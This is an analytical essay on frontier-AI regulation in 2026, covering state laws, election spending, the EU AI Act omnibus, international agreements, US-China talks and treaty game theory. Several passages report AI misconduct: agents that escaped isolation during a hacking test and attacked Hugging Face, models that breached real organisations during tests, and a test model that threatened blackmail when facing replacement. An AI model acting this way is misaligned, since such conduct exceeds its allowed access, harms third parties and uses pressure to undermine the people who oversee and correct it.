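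The most expensive contest was the June primary for a House seat in Manhattan. Leading the Future spent about $8 million against Alex Bores, one of the RAISE Act's two sponsors, and Public First spent about $15 million to support him. Bores lost even though his side spent more, and the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety. The loss might have discouraged other legislators from sponsoring frontier bills, but it is poor evidence that voters rejected Bores over the law or that the spending against him decided the race.

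Leading the Future may even have lost some support because of the victory. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, withdrew a planned donation of $25 million after employees protested about the race, and Ron Conway, the group's only named Democratic funder, later distanced himself from it.

In November, voters elected 41 of the 48 congressional candidates whom Leading the Future supported, and 10 of Public First's 17. Leading the Future had supported many candidates in safe seats, so its higher success rate is weak evidence of its influence. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) found that most of the money that AI and cryptocurrency groups spent on competitive races went to candidates who lost. Candidates who won did not always agree with the groups that had supported them. Byron Donalds, whom Leading the Future supported for governor of Florida, came out in favour of state AI regulation.

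Public First's successful candidates included Scott Wiener and Manny Rutinel, one of the architects of Colorado's AI Act. Rutinel won a House seat six months after his state replaced the Act. A policy entrepreneur can evidently gain from the publicity even when the law does not last. But both men were also helped by their party, their districts and a strong Democratic year, so their victories don't show that voters reward politicians for AI laws in particular.

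### Entrepreneurs, lighter duties or incidents?

These bills needed policy entrepreneurs, because people who might be saved from a future catastrophe do not ask for legislation. Wiener worked on the subject in California for two years. Bores and Senator Andrew Gounardes sponsored the RAISE Act, and Senator Mary Edly-Allen sponsored the Illinois bill. Three advocacy groups, Encode Justice, Secure AI Project and Economic Security California Action, formally sponsored SB 53.

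But bills that failed had policy entrepreneurs too. Wiener authored both SB 1047 and SB 53, so his effort can't explain why Newsom signed only one of them. Wiener also gave up most of what made his first bill expensive and still kept his coalition together, whereas the campaigners in Wilson's theory find it hard to compromise because their support depends on moral appeal.

Lighter duties explain more. They fit both of California's attempts and New York's amendments, and they explain why some developers changed sides. But they do not alone explain Illinois, whose law required more than the earlier two and met almost no opposition in the legislature. Companies probably judge a new law by what it adds to existing ones. After California and New York, Illinois added an audit of a plan that large developers already had to write, and gave them more than a year to prepare. The same audit would have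 been a bigger step in SB 53 in 2025, and Wiener had to drop an audit requirement from that bill.

Utah's HB 286 counts against this explanation, because it imposed a light burden and still failed. The White House's opposition probably mattered more in Utah than it would have in Illinois, because Utah's legislature is Republican. A light burden may reduce opposition from companies but not from a president who objects to state regulation in general.

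The third explanation is that incidents made a distant danger feel present. OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) describes the most dramatic one, in which a group of the company's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. The agents were supposed to be isolated from one another during a test of their hacking ability. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, later found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack.

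The dates rule this incident out as a cause of the three laws:

- 29 September 2025: California enacts SB 53.
- 19 December 2025: Hochul signs the RAISE Act.
- 27 May 2026: the Illinois legislature passes SB 315.
- 6 July 2026: Pritzker signs SB 315.
- 11 to 13 July 2026: the agents attack Hugging Face, which discloses the attack on 16 July.

A second set of incidents began earlier but became public even later. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured tests dating back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). These breaches can't have influenced Illinois legislators, who had not been told about them.

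News about what AI models could do may still have helped in Illinois. In April, about seven weeks before the vote, Anthropic had restricted its Mythos model because of its hacking ability. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes that recent advances had renewed attention to the risks. In California, evidence from laboratories partly took the place of incidents. Laboratory tests give legislators something concrete to discuss, though they don't provide a victim who can testify. The Assembly committee's analysis of SB 53 described a test in which an Anthropic model, told that an engineer was about to replace it, indicated that it would blackmail him over an affair.

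The incidents seem more likely to affect how states interpret and amend these laws than to explain why they passed. On a plain reading of SB 53, for example, OpenAI might not have had to report the Hugging Face attack as a loss of control, because nobody was killed or injured. Legislators who want such events reported can now cite this one.

### The White House accord and Congress

The federal government's main response to the summer's incidents was a voluntary agreement. On 29 September 2026, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026), it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company.

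The accord's content is surprisingly close to that of the state laws. A president who had tried to stop states from regulating AI endorsed outside auditors less than three months after Illinois became the first state to require them for frontier developers. The accord also followed a shock, as Wilson's theory would predict, but timing is the only link between the two. Other pressures had built up by then, including the approaching election.

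But the accord is not binding. A company that ignores it faces only embarrassment, whereas an Illinois developer that refuses an audit will be breaking the law. Because companies that didn't sign have promised nothing, a developer that spends money on careful audits may fall behind one that doesn't. Binding rules are supposed to solve this free-rider problem. The accord's advantage is speed, because it needed no votes in Congress.

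A federal bill would need 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster, and the president could then veto it. NDTV Profit points out that this makes it much easier for a determined opponent to stop or dilute a bill than for supporters to pass one. After the election, Congress still had not enacted a frontier safety law, and the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act and the FRONTIER Act were both pending.

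The newly elected members are unlikely to change this quickly. Wiener and Rutinel have experience writing AI laws, but both will be junior members of the House, and the 60-vote rule applies in the Senate. Some Republicans are also supportive. Celeste Maloy of Utah, whom Public First backed, has introduced a bill on evaluating AI systems for nuclear-related risks.

Federal preemption of the state laws is the most likely subject of a bargain, because Leading the Future's donors want one set of national rules and supporters of regulation want duties that apply in every state. The state laws give supporters leverage, since companies that dislike those laws have a reason to accept federal duties in exchange for replacing them. But if Congress replaced the state laws with weaker duties, a single vote could remove three of the few binding protections against catastrophic AI risk.

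## The EU AI Act and its postponed duties

The European Union's duties on the most capable AI models took effect in August 2025, five months before California's. In July 2026 the EU kept those duties, postponed its rules on AI in hiring, lending and similar decisions, and banned AI systems that make sexual images of people without their consent. Because one legislature made all three choices in a single law, comparing them avoids a problem with the American bill counts, in which deepfake and frontier bills often came from different states.

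### Three kinds of duty

The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its duties take effect in stages. It applies to every company that offers an AI system or a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever the company is based (annotated text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026).

The Act bans some practices, such as social scoring and, with limited exceptions, software that reads employees' emotions at work. It allows high-risk systems but requires their makers to manage risks, check the quality of their data and document how the system works. A system can count as high-risk because of its use, for example in recruitment, credit, health insurance or policing, or because it is part of a regulated product, such as a lift or a medical device.

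General-purpose models are the models behind chatbots and AI agents. Their developers must all keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. Developers of the most advanced models, which the Act describes as posing systemic risk, must also address dangers such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). These duties are the closest European equivalent to the American frontier laws.

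The European Union amended the AI Act through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), better known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The table shows how this law affected each kind of duty.

| Duty | Who gains | Original start | Start after the 2026 law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older bans, such as social scoring | People in the EU | 2 February 2025 | Unchanged |
| Ban on AI-made intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material | People in the images, and children | None | 2 December 2026 |
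| High-risk uses, such as recruitment | Applicants, borrowers, patients and others | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk systems in products | People who use the products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| General-purpose models, including systemic risk | The public, in Europe and elsewhere | 2 August 2025, with fines from 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |

### Why the high-risk duties moved

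The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed the omnibus on 19 November 2025. It became law on 27 July 2026, six days before the first high-risk duties would have started.

In the law's preamble, the European Union mainly blames missing technical standards for the delay. The Act sets general requirements, and standards are supposed to turn them into steps engineers can follow. A company that follows an official standard is also legally presumed to comply. The standards were late, and so were the national authorities that would enforce the rules. Starting on time would therefore have raised companies' costs by more than legislators thought justified. The Decoder's *Europe's answer to AI regulation complexity* cites Joerg Heidrich, an IT lawyer who also thought the August 2026 deadline was practically impossible to meet.

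Competitiveness was the other reason. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish conservative and one of the two members who steered the bill through the European Parliament, told entrepreneurs that "we are pressing the pause button on the AI Act". She wanted them to build their companies in Europe and keep them there. Her co-rapporteur, the Irish centrist Michael McNamara, put more weight on legal certainty and on preserving the Act's structure (the European Parliament's *AI Act*).

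Late standards can explain the new dates, but the omnibus also changed the Act's substance. It narrowed the definition of a safety component, so fewer products will count as high-risk. It moved AI in machinery to separate safety rules, which must offer equivalent protection by August 2028. It also gave concessions to companies with up to 750 employees. These changes seem to come more from the competitiveness agenda.

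The postponement will also permanently exempt some systems. A high-risk system already on the market when the duties begin must comply only if its maker later changes its design significantly. Suppose a company first sells a recruitment program in October 2027. Under the original timetable, the program would have had to comply from its first sale. Now the company can keep selling the same version to new customers after December 2027 without meeting the high-risk requirements. Software makers revise their products often, so many of these exemptions may be short. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030, whether or not their design changes.

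Unlike Colorado, the EU has so far kept most of the substance of the duties it postponed. It also set fixed dates that apply whether or not the standards are ready, so companies should not count on another extension, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). But if the standards are late again in 2027, companies will be able to make the same argument for delay that succeeded before.

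### How the imagery ban entered the bill

The ban followed a scandal over Grok, xAI's chatbot. Sexualised images that Grok had manipulated, possibly including child abuse material, appeared on the social network X. The Commission then opened an investigation into X in January 2026 under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. Khaleej Times' *European Union strikes deal to ban sexualised AI deepfakes* (2026) connects the ban to global outrage over these images.

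The Commission had proposed the omnibus about two months before it opened that investigation. On 18 March, two parliamentary committees approved a version that included a ban, by 101 votes to 9 with 8 abstentions (Agence Europe's *Report on revision of Artificial Intelligence Act largely adopted*). The full Parliament adopted its negotiating position eight days later, by 569 votes to 45 with 23 abstentions (the European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act*).

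Parliament then had to agree on a text with the Council, which represents the member states' governments. Both sides had hoped to finish in late April, but they disagreed about which product safety laws should fall under the Act, according to Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI*. They reached a deal on 7 May, and the governments' representatives confirmed it on 13 May.

The ban probably passed faster because it was in the same bill as the delay. If the omnibus had not become law by 2 August, the high-risk duties would have started without standards, so negotiators had a strong reason to finish. A separate bill on sexual images would have had many supporters but no such deadline. The ban may also have helped the delay pass, because it gave members something to show voters who disliked concessions to industry.

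In the final vote on 16 June, 423 members voted for the omnibus, 57 voted against and 174 abstained. Support had fallen from 89% of those taking part in March to 65%, almost entirely because more members abstained. Members who wanted the ban but disliked the delay had an obvious reason to abstain, but others may have done so because they objected to the changes on machinery. The totals don't show how many members abstained for each reason, and they don't measure support for the ban by itself.

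### What the ban requires

A company may not offer an AI system whose purpose is to make realistic intimate images of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent, or to make child sexual abuse material. The ban also covers systems with other purposes if such material is a foreseeable and repeatable result and the company has not taken reasonable precautions. The European Union's examples of precautions include training a model to refuse, filtering its output and acting on reports of abuse. People and organisations that use a system break the ban only if they set out to make such material.

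Unlike most American state laws on sexual deepfakes, the European ban applies to the company that built the tool, so European legislators were willing to impose a burden on AI developers. That burden is limited for companies that already filter sexual content. The ban does put companies whose only product is a "nudification" app out of business, but few politicians would want to defend them.

*New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) gives the maximum fine as €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Unlike the high-risk duties, the ban also covers systems that were on sale before it started.

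Which authority enforces the Act will depend on who built the tool. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) points out that national authorities, which supervise most AI systems, can act only once their governments have set them up. The omnibus gave the Commission's AI Office exclusive responsibility, with some exceptions, for systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model and for AI inside very large platforms. A case about Grok on X would therefore probably go to the Commission, while a case about a small app built on another company's model would go to a national authority that may be newly established.

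### Enforcement against the developers of advanced models

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict access to them and fine their developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). A developer with a worldwide turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. The maximum fine for breaching the EU's duties on distant, shared risks is therefore far higher than under California's SB 53, which sets a limit of $1 million per violation.

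The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August. In one set, it asked about safety, security, outside evaluations and the monitoring of models after release. The Commission did not name the recipients, but its vice-president Henna Virkkunen reportedly confirmed that they included developers of some of the world's most advanced models. The other set went to more than 30 companies that had neither published a summary of their training data nor joined informal talks with the AI Office, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. If a company's answers are inadequate, the AI Office can conduct its own evaluation of the model.

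The summer's incidents with AI agents made the Commission more outspoken. On 11 September its spokesman Thomas Regnier said it was high time for developers to "get their house in order". He added that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, 2026). etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reports that the Commission is also building its own secure facilities for testing advanced models.

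A request for information is a much milder step than a recall. The Commission does use its stronger powers under other digital laws, and in July it fined Google €890 million for breaking competition rules for large platforms. But the AI Act does not cover research, testing or development before a developer puts a model on the market. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, so OpenAI could argue that the Act did not apply to any unreleased model involved.

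### Do the three outcomes fit the claim?

The imagery ban fits the claim very well. The victims of such imagery are identifiable, many of them live in Europe, and they benefit as soon as a tool that makes it becomes unavailable or starts blocking requests for it.

The delay fits less well, because the high-risk duties would also have fairly immediate and local benefits, protecting European job applicants and borrowers soon after companies complied. As in Colorado, though, those people would seldom notice the protection. The delay therefore supports the idea that benefits have to be visible, and gives little support to the idea that being immediate and local is enough.

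The systemic-risk duties are the hardest to reconcile with the claim. Their benefits are the most distant of the three, the least visible and the most widely shared with other countries. If legislators cared mainly about near-term or local benefits, they should have postponed these duties first, but the omnibus left them unchanged. The summer's incidents can't explain this, because Parliament's final vote came almost four weeks before the attack on Hugging Face.

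One possible reason is that the general-purpose duties had already started when the Commission proposed the omnibus, and postponing a future duty is easier than suspending one that companies already follow. But the omnibus did weaken at least one duty already in force. Since February 2025, companies that make or use AI had to ensure that their staff understood it well enough. The omnibus requires them only to take measures that support such understanding, without guaranteeing a particular level. Legislators thought the old duty was too burdensome, especially for smaller companies.

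A second reason is that the missing standards affected only the high-risk part. Developers of general-purpose models already had a voluntary code of practice that explained how to comply. According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the AI Office expected them to have signed the code or to meet its three chapters in another way. The code gives companies specific guidance, although signing it does not create the legal presumption that an official standard does. A developer that had organised its safety work around the code in 2025 also had less to gain from a delay in 2026.

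The standards were late partly because the high-risk rules are so broad. The rules cover schools, banks, hospitals, border police and makers of lifts, and agreeing on technical standards for all of them takes longer than for one kind of model. That breadth also gave many industries the same reason to ask for more time. Far fewer companies develop general-purpose models, and fewer still develop those with systemic risk.

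Nearly every organisation with its own chatbot must now tell users that they are talking to a machine. That duty began on schedule in August 2026, so breadth alone did not lead to a delay. It costs very little, whereas the duties that the omnibus postponed or weakened were mostly both broad and expensive, which is consistent with what happened in Colorado.

The location of the companies may also have mattered. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are American, so much of the cost of the systemic-risk duties falls outside Europe, while Europeans share in the protection. California, home to many of these companies, is in the opposite position. A European politician who delays the rules on recruitment software helps employers in her own country, whereas delaying the rules on frontier models would mostly help foreign companies. If European developers catch up, she will have more reason to listen to their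 requests for a delay.

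## International agreements on AI

The EU's laws bind its 27 member countries, but wider agreements bind only the governments that choose to join them. Governments have adopted many international texts on AI since 2023, but at the end of November 2026, none of those in force limited how powerful a model a company may train or how fast it may do so. The table lists the main texts from most to least binding.

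| Agreement | Who has joined | Status in late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Council of Europe convention on AI | 21 signatories, one of which has ratified | Binding once in force, but not yet in force |
| World AI Cooperation Organization | 38 signatories, including China and Russia | Founding agreement signed |
| UN scientific panel and dialogue | Open to all UN members | Set up by resolution, to advise and discuss |
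| Summit declarations, 2023 to 2026 | Different countries each time | Not binding |
| US-China incident channel and understanding on military AI | The United States and China | Announced, with few details |

### A treaty that is not yet in force

In May 2024, ministers of the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states that is separate from the EU, adopted the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence. Ten parties, including the United States, the United Kingdom and the EU, signed it when it opened for signature on 5 September 2024. Albania became the 21st signatory in June 2026, according to the Council of Europe (2026), but China has not signed.

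Signing the Council of Europe's AI convention only announces an intention to join, and signatories take on its duties when they ratify it. The convention takes effect just over three months after five signatories, including at least three members of the Council, have ratified it (BABL AI's *Council of Europe Opens Historic AI and Human Rights Treaty for Signatures*). In late October 2026, the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* listed only one ratification, by the EU on 15 May. The EU is not a member of the Council, so the convention needs four more ratifications, at least three of them from members. If all four came in December 2026, it would take effect on 1 April 2027.

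The EU could ratify the Framework Convention on AI with little extra work because it had already passed the AI Act, through which it declared it would apply the convention to companies. The European Parliament gave its consent by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions, according to European Interest's *Parliament approves EU signature of Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

The Council of Europe's AI convention requires its parties to keep the use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Article 3 excludes much of what worries people about frontier models. Parties need not apply the convention to activities that protect their national security, although those activities must still respect international law. The convention does not cover national defence or most research on unreleased systems. Parties can either apply its rules to private companies,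 as Norway has said it will, or take "other appropriate measures", as Ukraine chose to do.

China has promoted a different body, the World AI Cooperation Organization. On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to found it, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). Indonesia, Pakistan and Russia were among the signatories, and UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended. Stan (2026), in *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai*, calls the agreement a treaty, but Xinhua lists its aims as cooperation and "healthy and orderly development" and mentions no limits on AI systems.

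The World AI Cooperation Organisation had 38 signatories by late November, according to *Россия стала соучредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества в области ИИ* (2026), an article on the Russian business site Клерк.ру. The article gives 26 November as the date the agreement takes effect, though this may apply only to Russia. It describes the organisation's work as sharing technology, aligning national strategies and bringing AI into industry and medicine. Member governments could expect domestic benefits from this work fairly soon, which may be one reason the agreement attracted more signatures in four months than the European convention did in two years.

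### The UN panel and the summits

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts and an annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel summarises evidence but may not prescribe policy, and it does not cover military AI. The United States still objected. In February 2026, 117 countries voted to approve the panel's members, and only the United States and Paraguay voted against.

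A series of summits has produced declarations that anyone can sign without changing a law.

| Summit | Declaration | Notable absences |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" | None of the leading AI powers |
| Seoul, May 2024 | 27 countries and the EU agreed to work on thresholds for severe risk | China, which took part in the summit |
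| Paris, February 2025 | About 60 countries and organisations supported inclusive and sustainable AI | The United States and the United Kingdom |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | More than 80 countries endorsed voluntary cooperation | None of the leading AI powers |

The number of signatories grew as the subject moved from catastrophe to development. But refusing to sign did not always mean a lack of interest in safety. The British government complained that the Paris text had too little about national security and too little practical clarity on global governance, whereas US Vice-President JD Vance warned in his speech there against excessive regulation.

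Signing a declaration doesn't show much commitment. The United States endorsed the New Delhi declaration, but Michael Kratsios, who led its delegation, said at the same summit that his government totally rejected global governance of AI.

### The US-China incident channel

The United States and China, the two countries that matter most for frontier AI, have mostly dealt with each other directly. Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, met in Washington in September 2026. According to *Before the first AI crisis*, an analysis from the Institute for Security and Technology (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026), the summit ended "without a formal AI agreement" but produced a plan for a channel through which each government could contact the other about AI incidents. The leaders also agreed to start a regular dialogue on AI, which the White House said would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026,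 *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*).

The two governments could use the channel to explain that an AI incident was not a deliberate attack. If AI agents from an American company broke into a Chinese power grid, as OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, officials in Beijing might think the intrusion was deliberate. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, points out that it is unclear how either government would convince the other that such an intrusion wasn't an attack. In the same article, Stephen Wu, an investment manager, asks whether an "incident" would include a stolen model or a market crash, and who would answer the call.

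US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted the United States and China to be able to warn each other promptly about serious incidents involving their own models. Two days before the two countries' leaders met again, public statements still did not specify who would staff the channel or what would follow a warning (EconoTimes, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026).

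At the meeting in Shenzhen on 19 November, Xi called for coordination against AI's safety risks and for keeping AI under human control (Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026)). The next day, Trump announced that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails". He gave no details of what the guardrails would be or when negotiations would start (KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026)).

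Bessent described a more specific result, an understanding on military AI. He gave two versions in a single interview, quoted in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. The first was that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and the second was that no "major military operation" should start without a person. A drone that chose its own target in a minor skirmish would break the first version but perhaps not the second. A week later, neither government had explained how the understanding would work, according to Udinmwen (2026) in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. The understanding still goes further than the November 2024 statement by Xi and President Biden, which covered only decisions to use nuclear weapons.

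Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department had further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad. Bessent also said that the best defence against dangerous Chinese models was for American laboratories to stay ahead. The two governments are discussing shared dangers while competing for the lead in AI. Their caution about shared rules matches public opinion in both countries. Lundgren and Tallberg found that Americans had no clear preference for international rules over national ones, while people in China preferred national rules.

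### Calls for a coordinated slowdown

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on catastrophic risks, published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. If the laboratories would not do so quickly, the letter asked governments to impose a moratorium, but no government did. In October 2025 the institute organised a shorter statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it could be done safely and the public strongly supported it.

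In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (12 September 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing outside evaluators within AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating globally. Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for other companies. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed that frontier AI development needed pacing and promised to match that commitment, according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026).

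Amodei's proposals get harder to carry out as they depend on more parties. A company can let in outside evaluators on its own and lose little if its rivals don't, and this is the only proposal the companies have promised to follow so far. Slowing down alone would give rivals a lead, and competitors who agree to slow down together risk breaking antitrust law. An agreement among American companies also wouldn't bind Chinese ones.

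Trump responded within days that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president, Axios reported. The White House accord he signed at the end of September does not cover the pace of development. In Shenzhen he opposed global rules that could constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). A day later he announced joint guardrails with Xi. He may see no contradiction, because a deal between two leaders leaves him far more control than a global treaty would. Xi's call for human control would not necessarily require either country to slow AI development.

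### A game between two states

A simple game shows why two governments might both want a slowdown and still not get one. Suppose states A and B each decide whether to restrain their AI developers or let them race. A state that restrains its developers loses 6 in growth and military advantage. Its restraint also lowers the risk of a catastrophe, and this lower risk is worth 4 to each state, even if the other state lets its developers race. The table lists A's result first.

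| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains | 2, 2 | −2, 4 |
| A races | 4, −2 | 0, 0 |

If both A and B restrain, each gains 4 from its own restraint and 4 from the other's, and loses 6 by restraining, which leaves 2. If only A restrains, A gains 4 and loses 6, while B gains 4 and loses nothing. Whatever B does, A is better off by 2 if it races, and the same holds for B. Both therefore race and end up with 0, although each could have had 2.

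Verification can remove the incentive to cheat. Suppose two states agree to restrain, and each gets 2 if both keep the agreement. A state that secretly races gets 4 if it isn't caught. If it is caught, the other state starts racing too, and both get 0. When inspectors or satellites have an 80% chance of catching a cheater, cheating yields 0.8 on average, which is less than the 2 from keeping the agreement. At a 30% chance of detection, cheating would yield 2.8 and the agreement would collapse. Cheating and keeping the agreement yield the same average when the chance of detection is 50%.

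Those figures assume that a state that cheats gains only 4 before anyone notices. If a secret lead of a few months could give one state a lasting military advantage worth 20, the chance of detection would have to exceed 90% to deter cheating. Inspections can also do harm, because inspectors in a data centre may learn how a company trains its models. If that harm exceeded 2 for each state, no state would gain from an agreement.

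Even good verification doesn't guarantee trust. With an 80% chance of detecting cheating, a state that expects the other to cheat would still lose 0.4 on average by keeping the agreement, so it would rather race. Both states therefore need some reason to believe the other wants the agreement to work, and regular talks might provide one.

A larger private benefit can make an agreement almost unnecessary. Suppose each state also gains a private benefit of 3 from restraint, for example because its own companies' agents break into fewer of its hospitals and banks. A state that restrains alone now gets 1 instead of −2, which is better than the 0 it would get if both raced. If both restrain, each gets 5, which is better than the 4 it would get by racing while the other restrains. Any private benefit above 2 makes restraint the better choice whatever the other state does. But if only A has such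 a benefit, A will restrain and B will still race, so A would still want a treaty that gets B to restrain.

### Montreal and Kyoto

Comparing two well-known environmental treaties comes close to testing the role of private benefits. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 phased out chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals used in refrigerators and spray cans, because they destroy the ozone layer that protects people from ultraviolet light. The US Senate approved it unanimously, and every member of the UN eventually joined. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set limits on greenhouse gas emissions for industrial countries. The Senate had already voted 95 to 0 against joining such a treaty, and the United States never ratified the protocol.

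The Montreal and Kyoto Protocols both offered countries shared benefits that would arrive over many decades. In *Environment and Statecraft* (2003), the economist Scott Barrett used US Environmental Protection Agency estimates to show what the Montreal Protocol was worth to the United States. In *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein compared those figures with estimates for Kyoto by the economists William Nordhaus and Joseph Boyer. All the figures are in billions of dollars and cover only the United States.

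| Policy | Benefits | Costs | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal Protocol | 3,575 | 21 | 3,554 |
| The same cuts in CFCs by the United States alone | 1,363 | 21 | 1,342 |
| Kyoto Protocol | 12 | 325 | −313 |
| The same cuts in emissions by the United States alone | 0 | 325 | −325 |

The ozone figures show that an agreement can succeed even when much of its benefit is shared. About 62% of the American benefit from Montreal, or $2,212 billion, depended on what other countries did. The remaining $1,363 billion, the private benefit in the game's terms, was about 65 times the cost. That is far above the threshold, so the United States would have gained from acting even if no other country had. Kyoto would have cost the United States about 27 times what it gained, even if every other party had complied.

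The distance of the benefits didn't stop the Montreal Protocol either. Most of its projected value to Americans came from avoided skin cancer deaths, counted through 2165. Putting a dollar value on lives saved so far in the future is speculative, and a different discount rate would give a very different number. But even if the benefits of acting alone were only a tenth of the estimate, they would still be more than six times the cost.

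The Kyoto estimate is easier to dispute. The protocol required no cuts from developing countries, whose emissions were growing fastest, and its first limits applied only from 2008 to 2012. The estimated benefits to the United States would have been larger if the treaty had covered more countries for longer, or if warming had been assumed to do more damage. The figures therefore apply only to this treaty and do not show that cutting emissions could never be worth the cost.

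Many other countries could have benefited from the repaired ozone layer without giving up CFCs, so self-interest does not fully explain why so many joined Montreal. Barrett emphasises that parties restricted trade in CFCs, and products containing them, with countries that stayed out. If a state that restrains in the game can impose a trade penalty of 3 on one that races, racing while the other restrains yields 1 instead of 4, so joining is better. Poorer countries also received money to help them give up CFCs. Kyoto had no comparable penalty for staying out, and Canada suffered little when it withdrew in 2011.

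Industry made a difference too. DuPont, the largest American producer of CFCs, came to support international controls shortly before the Montreal Protocol. A treaty would hold its foreign competitors to the same limits, and DuPont could expect to sell substitutes for CFCs, whereas oil and coal companies had no such substitute to sell.

### Is free riding the real obstacle?

In *Prisoners of the Wrong Dilemma* (2020), political scientists Michaël Aklin and Matto Mildenberger argue that conflict within countries explains climate inaction better than free riding between them, the usual explanation for the Kyoto Protocol's troubles. Climate policies impose losses on some industries, workers and regions and bring new business to others. Governments adopt these policies when the likely winners have more political power, and retreat from them when the losers regain it.

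They test this by asking whether governments react to each other. If fear of free riders were the main obstacle, countries should hold back when others do. But the EU, Japan and Canada all ratified the Kyoto Protocol after President George W. Bush had rejected it in 2001. Many governments have also adopted climate policies without waiting for promises from others. Governments often change course after domestic events. Australia, for example, introduced a carbon price in 2012 and abolished it in 2014, after an election that brought the policy's opponents to power.

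Amanda Kennard and Keith Schnakenberg reply, in *Comment: Global Climate Policy and Collective Action* (2023), that the test does not separate the two explanations. In the game above, State A races whether B races or restrains, so the simplest theory of free riding predicts that states will not react to one another. Free riding could also explain why the policies countries adopt alone are so modest, because a government will stop at the point where its own share of the benefit no longer covers the cost.

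The two explanations can also work together, because domestic politics affects how much weight a government gives to the cost of restraining. In the version of the game with a private benefit of 3, a state gains 7 from restraining, which exceeds the cost of 6. With the other state unchanged, the government will race if AI developers have enough influence to make it treat that cost as 9, and it will restrain even with a smaller private benefit if voters who dislike AI make it treat the cost as 4.

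AI policy offers some support for both explanations. The EU, California and Illinois regulated frontier developers without a promise from China, as Aklin and Mildenberger would expect. American chip policy also reflects disagreement within the government. KJZZ reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick favoured selling American chips to China, while Bessent took a harder line. Officials in Beijing attribute the latest restrictions to divisions within the administration, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*.

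Trump has long argued that regulation would help China win the AI race. Aklin and Mildenberger note that opponents of climate policy also pointed to what rivals would do, and that this kind of argument can be a respectable excuse for protecting an industry. A good test of sincerity would be whether Americans who cite the race dropped their objections if China adopted strict limits. China has required security assessments of public chatbots since 2023 with no visible effect on the debate in Washington, but this is weak evidence because those rules are largely about controlling political content.

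### Ozone, climate or arms control?

The agreement to protect the ozone layer is a hopeful precedent for AI. A few companies made most of the world's CFCs, and a few companies, mostly American and Chinese, develop frontier models. These models depend on advanced chips that even fewer companies can make. Some of the danger also falls on the country that creates it, since an AI agent that escapes from a test in California can attack American websites first. Some leading developers now support rules that would also bind their rivals, as DuPont did with CFCs.

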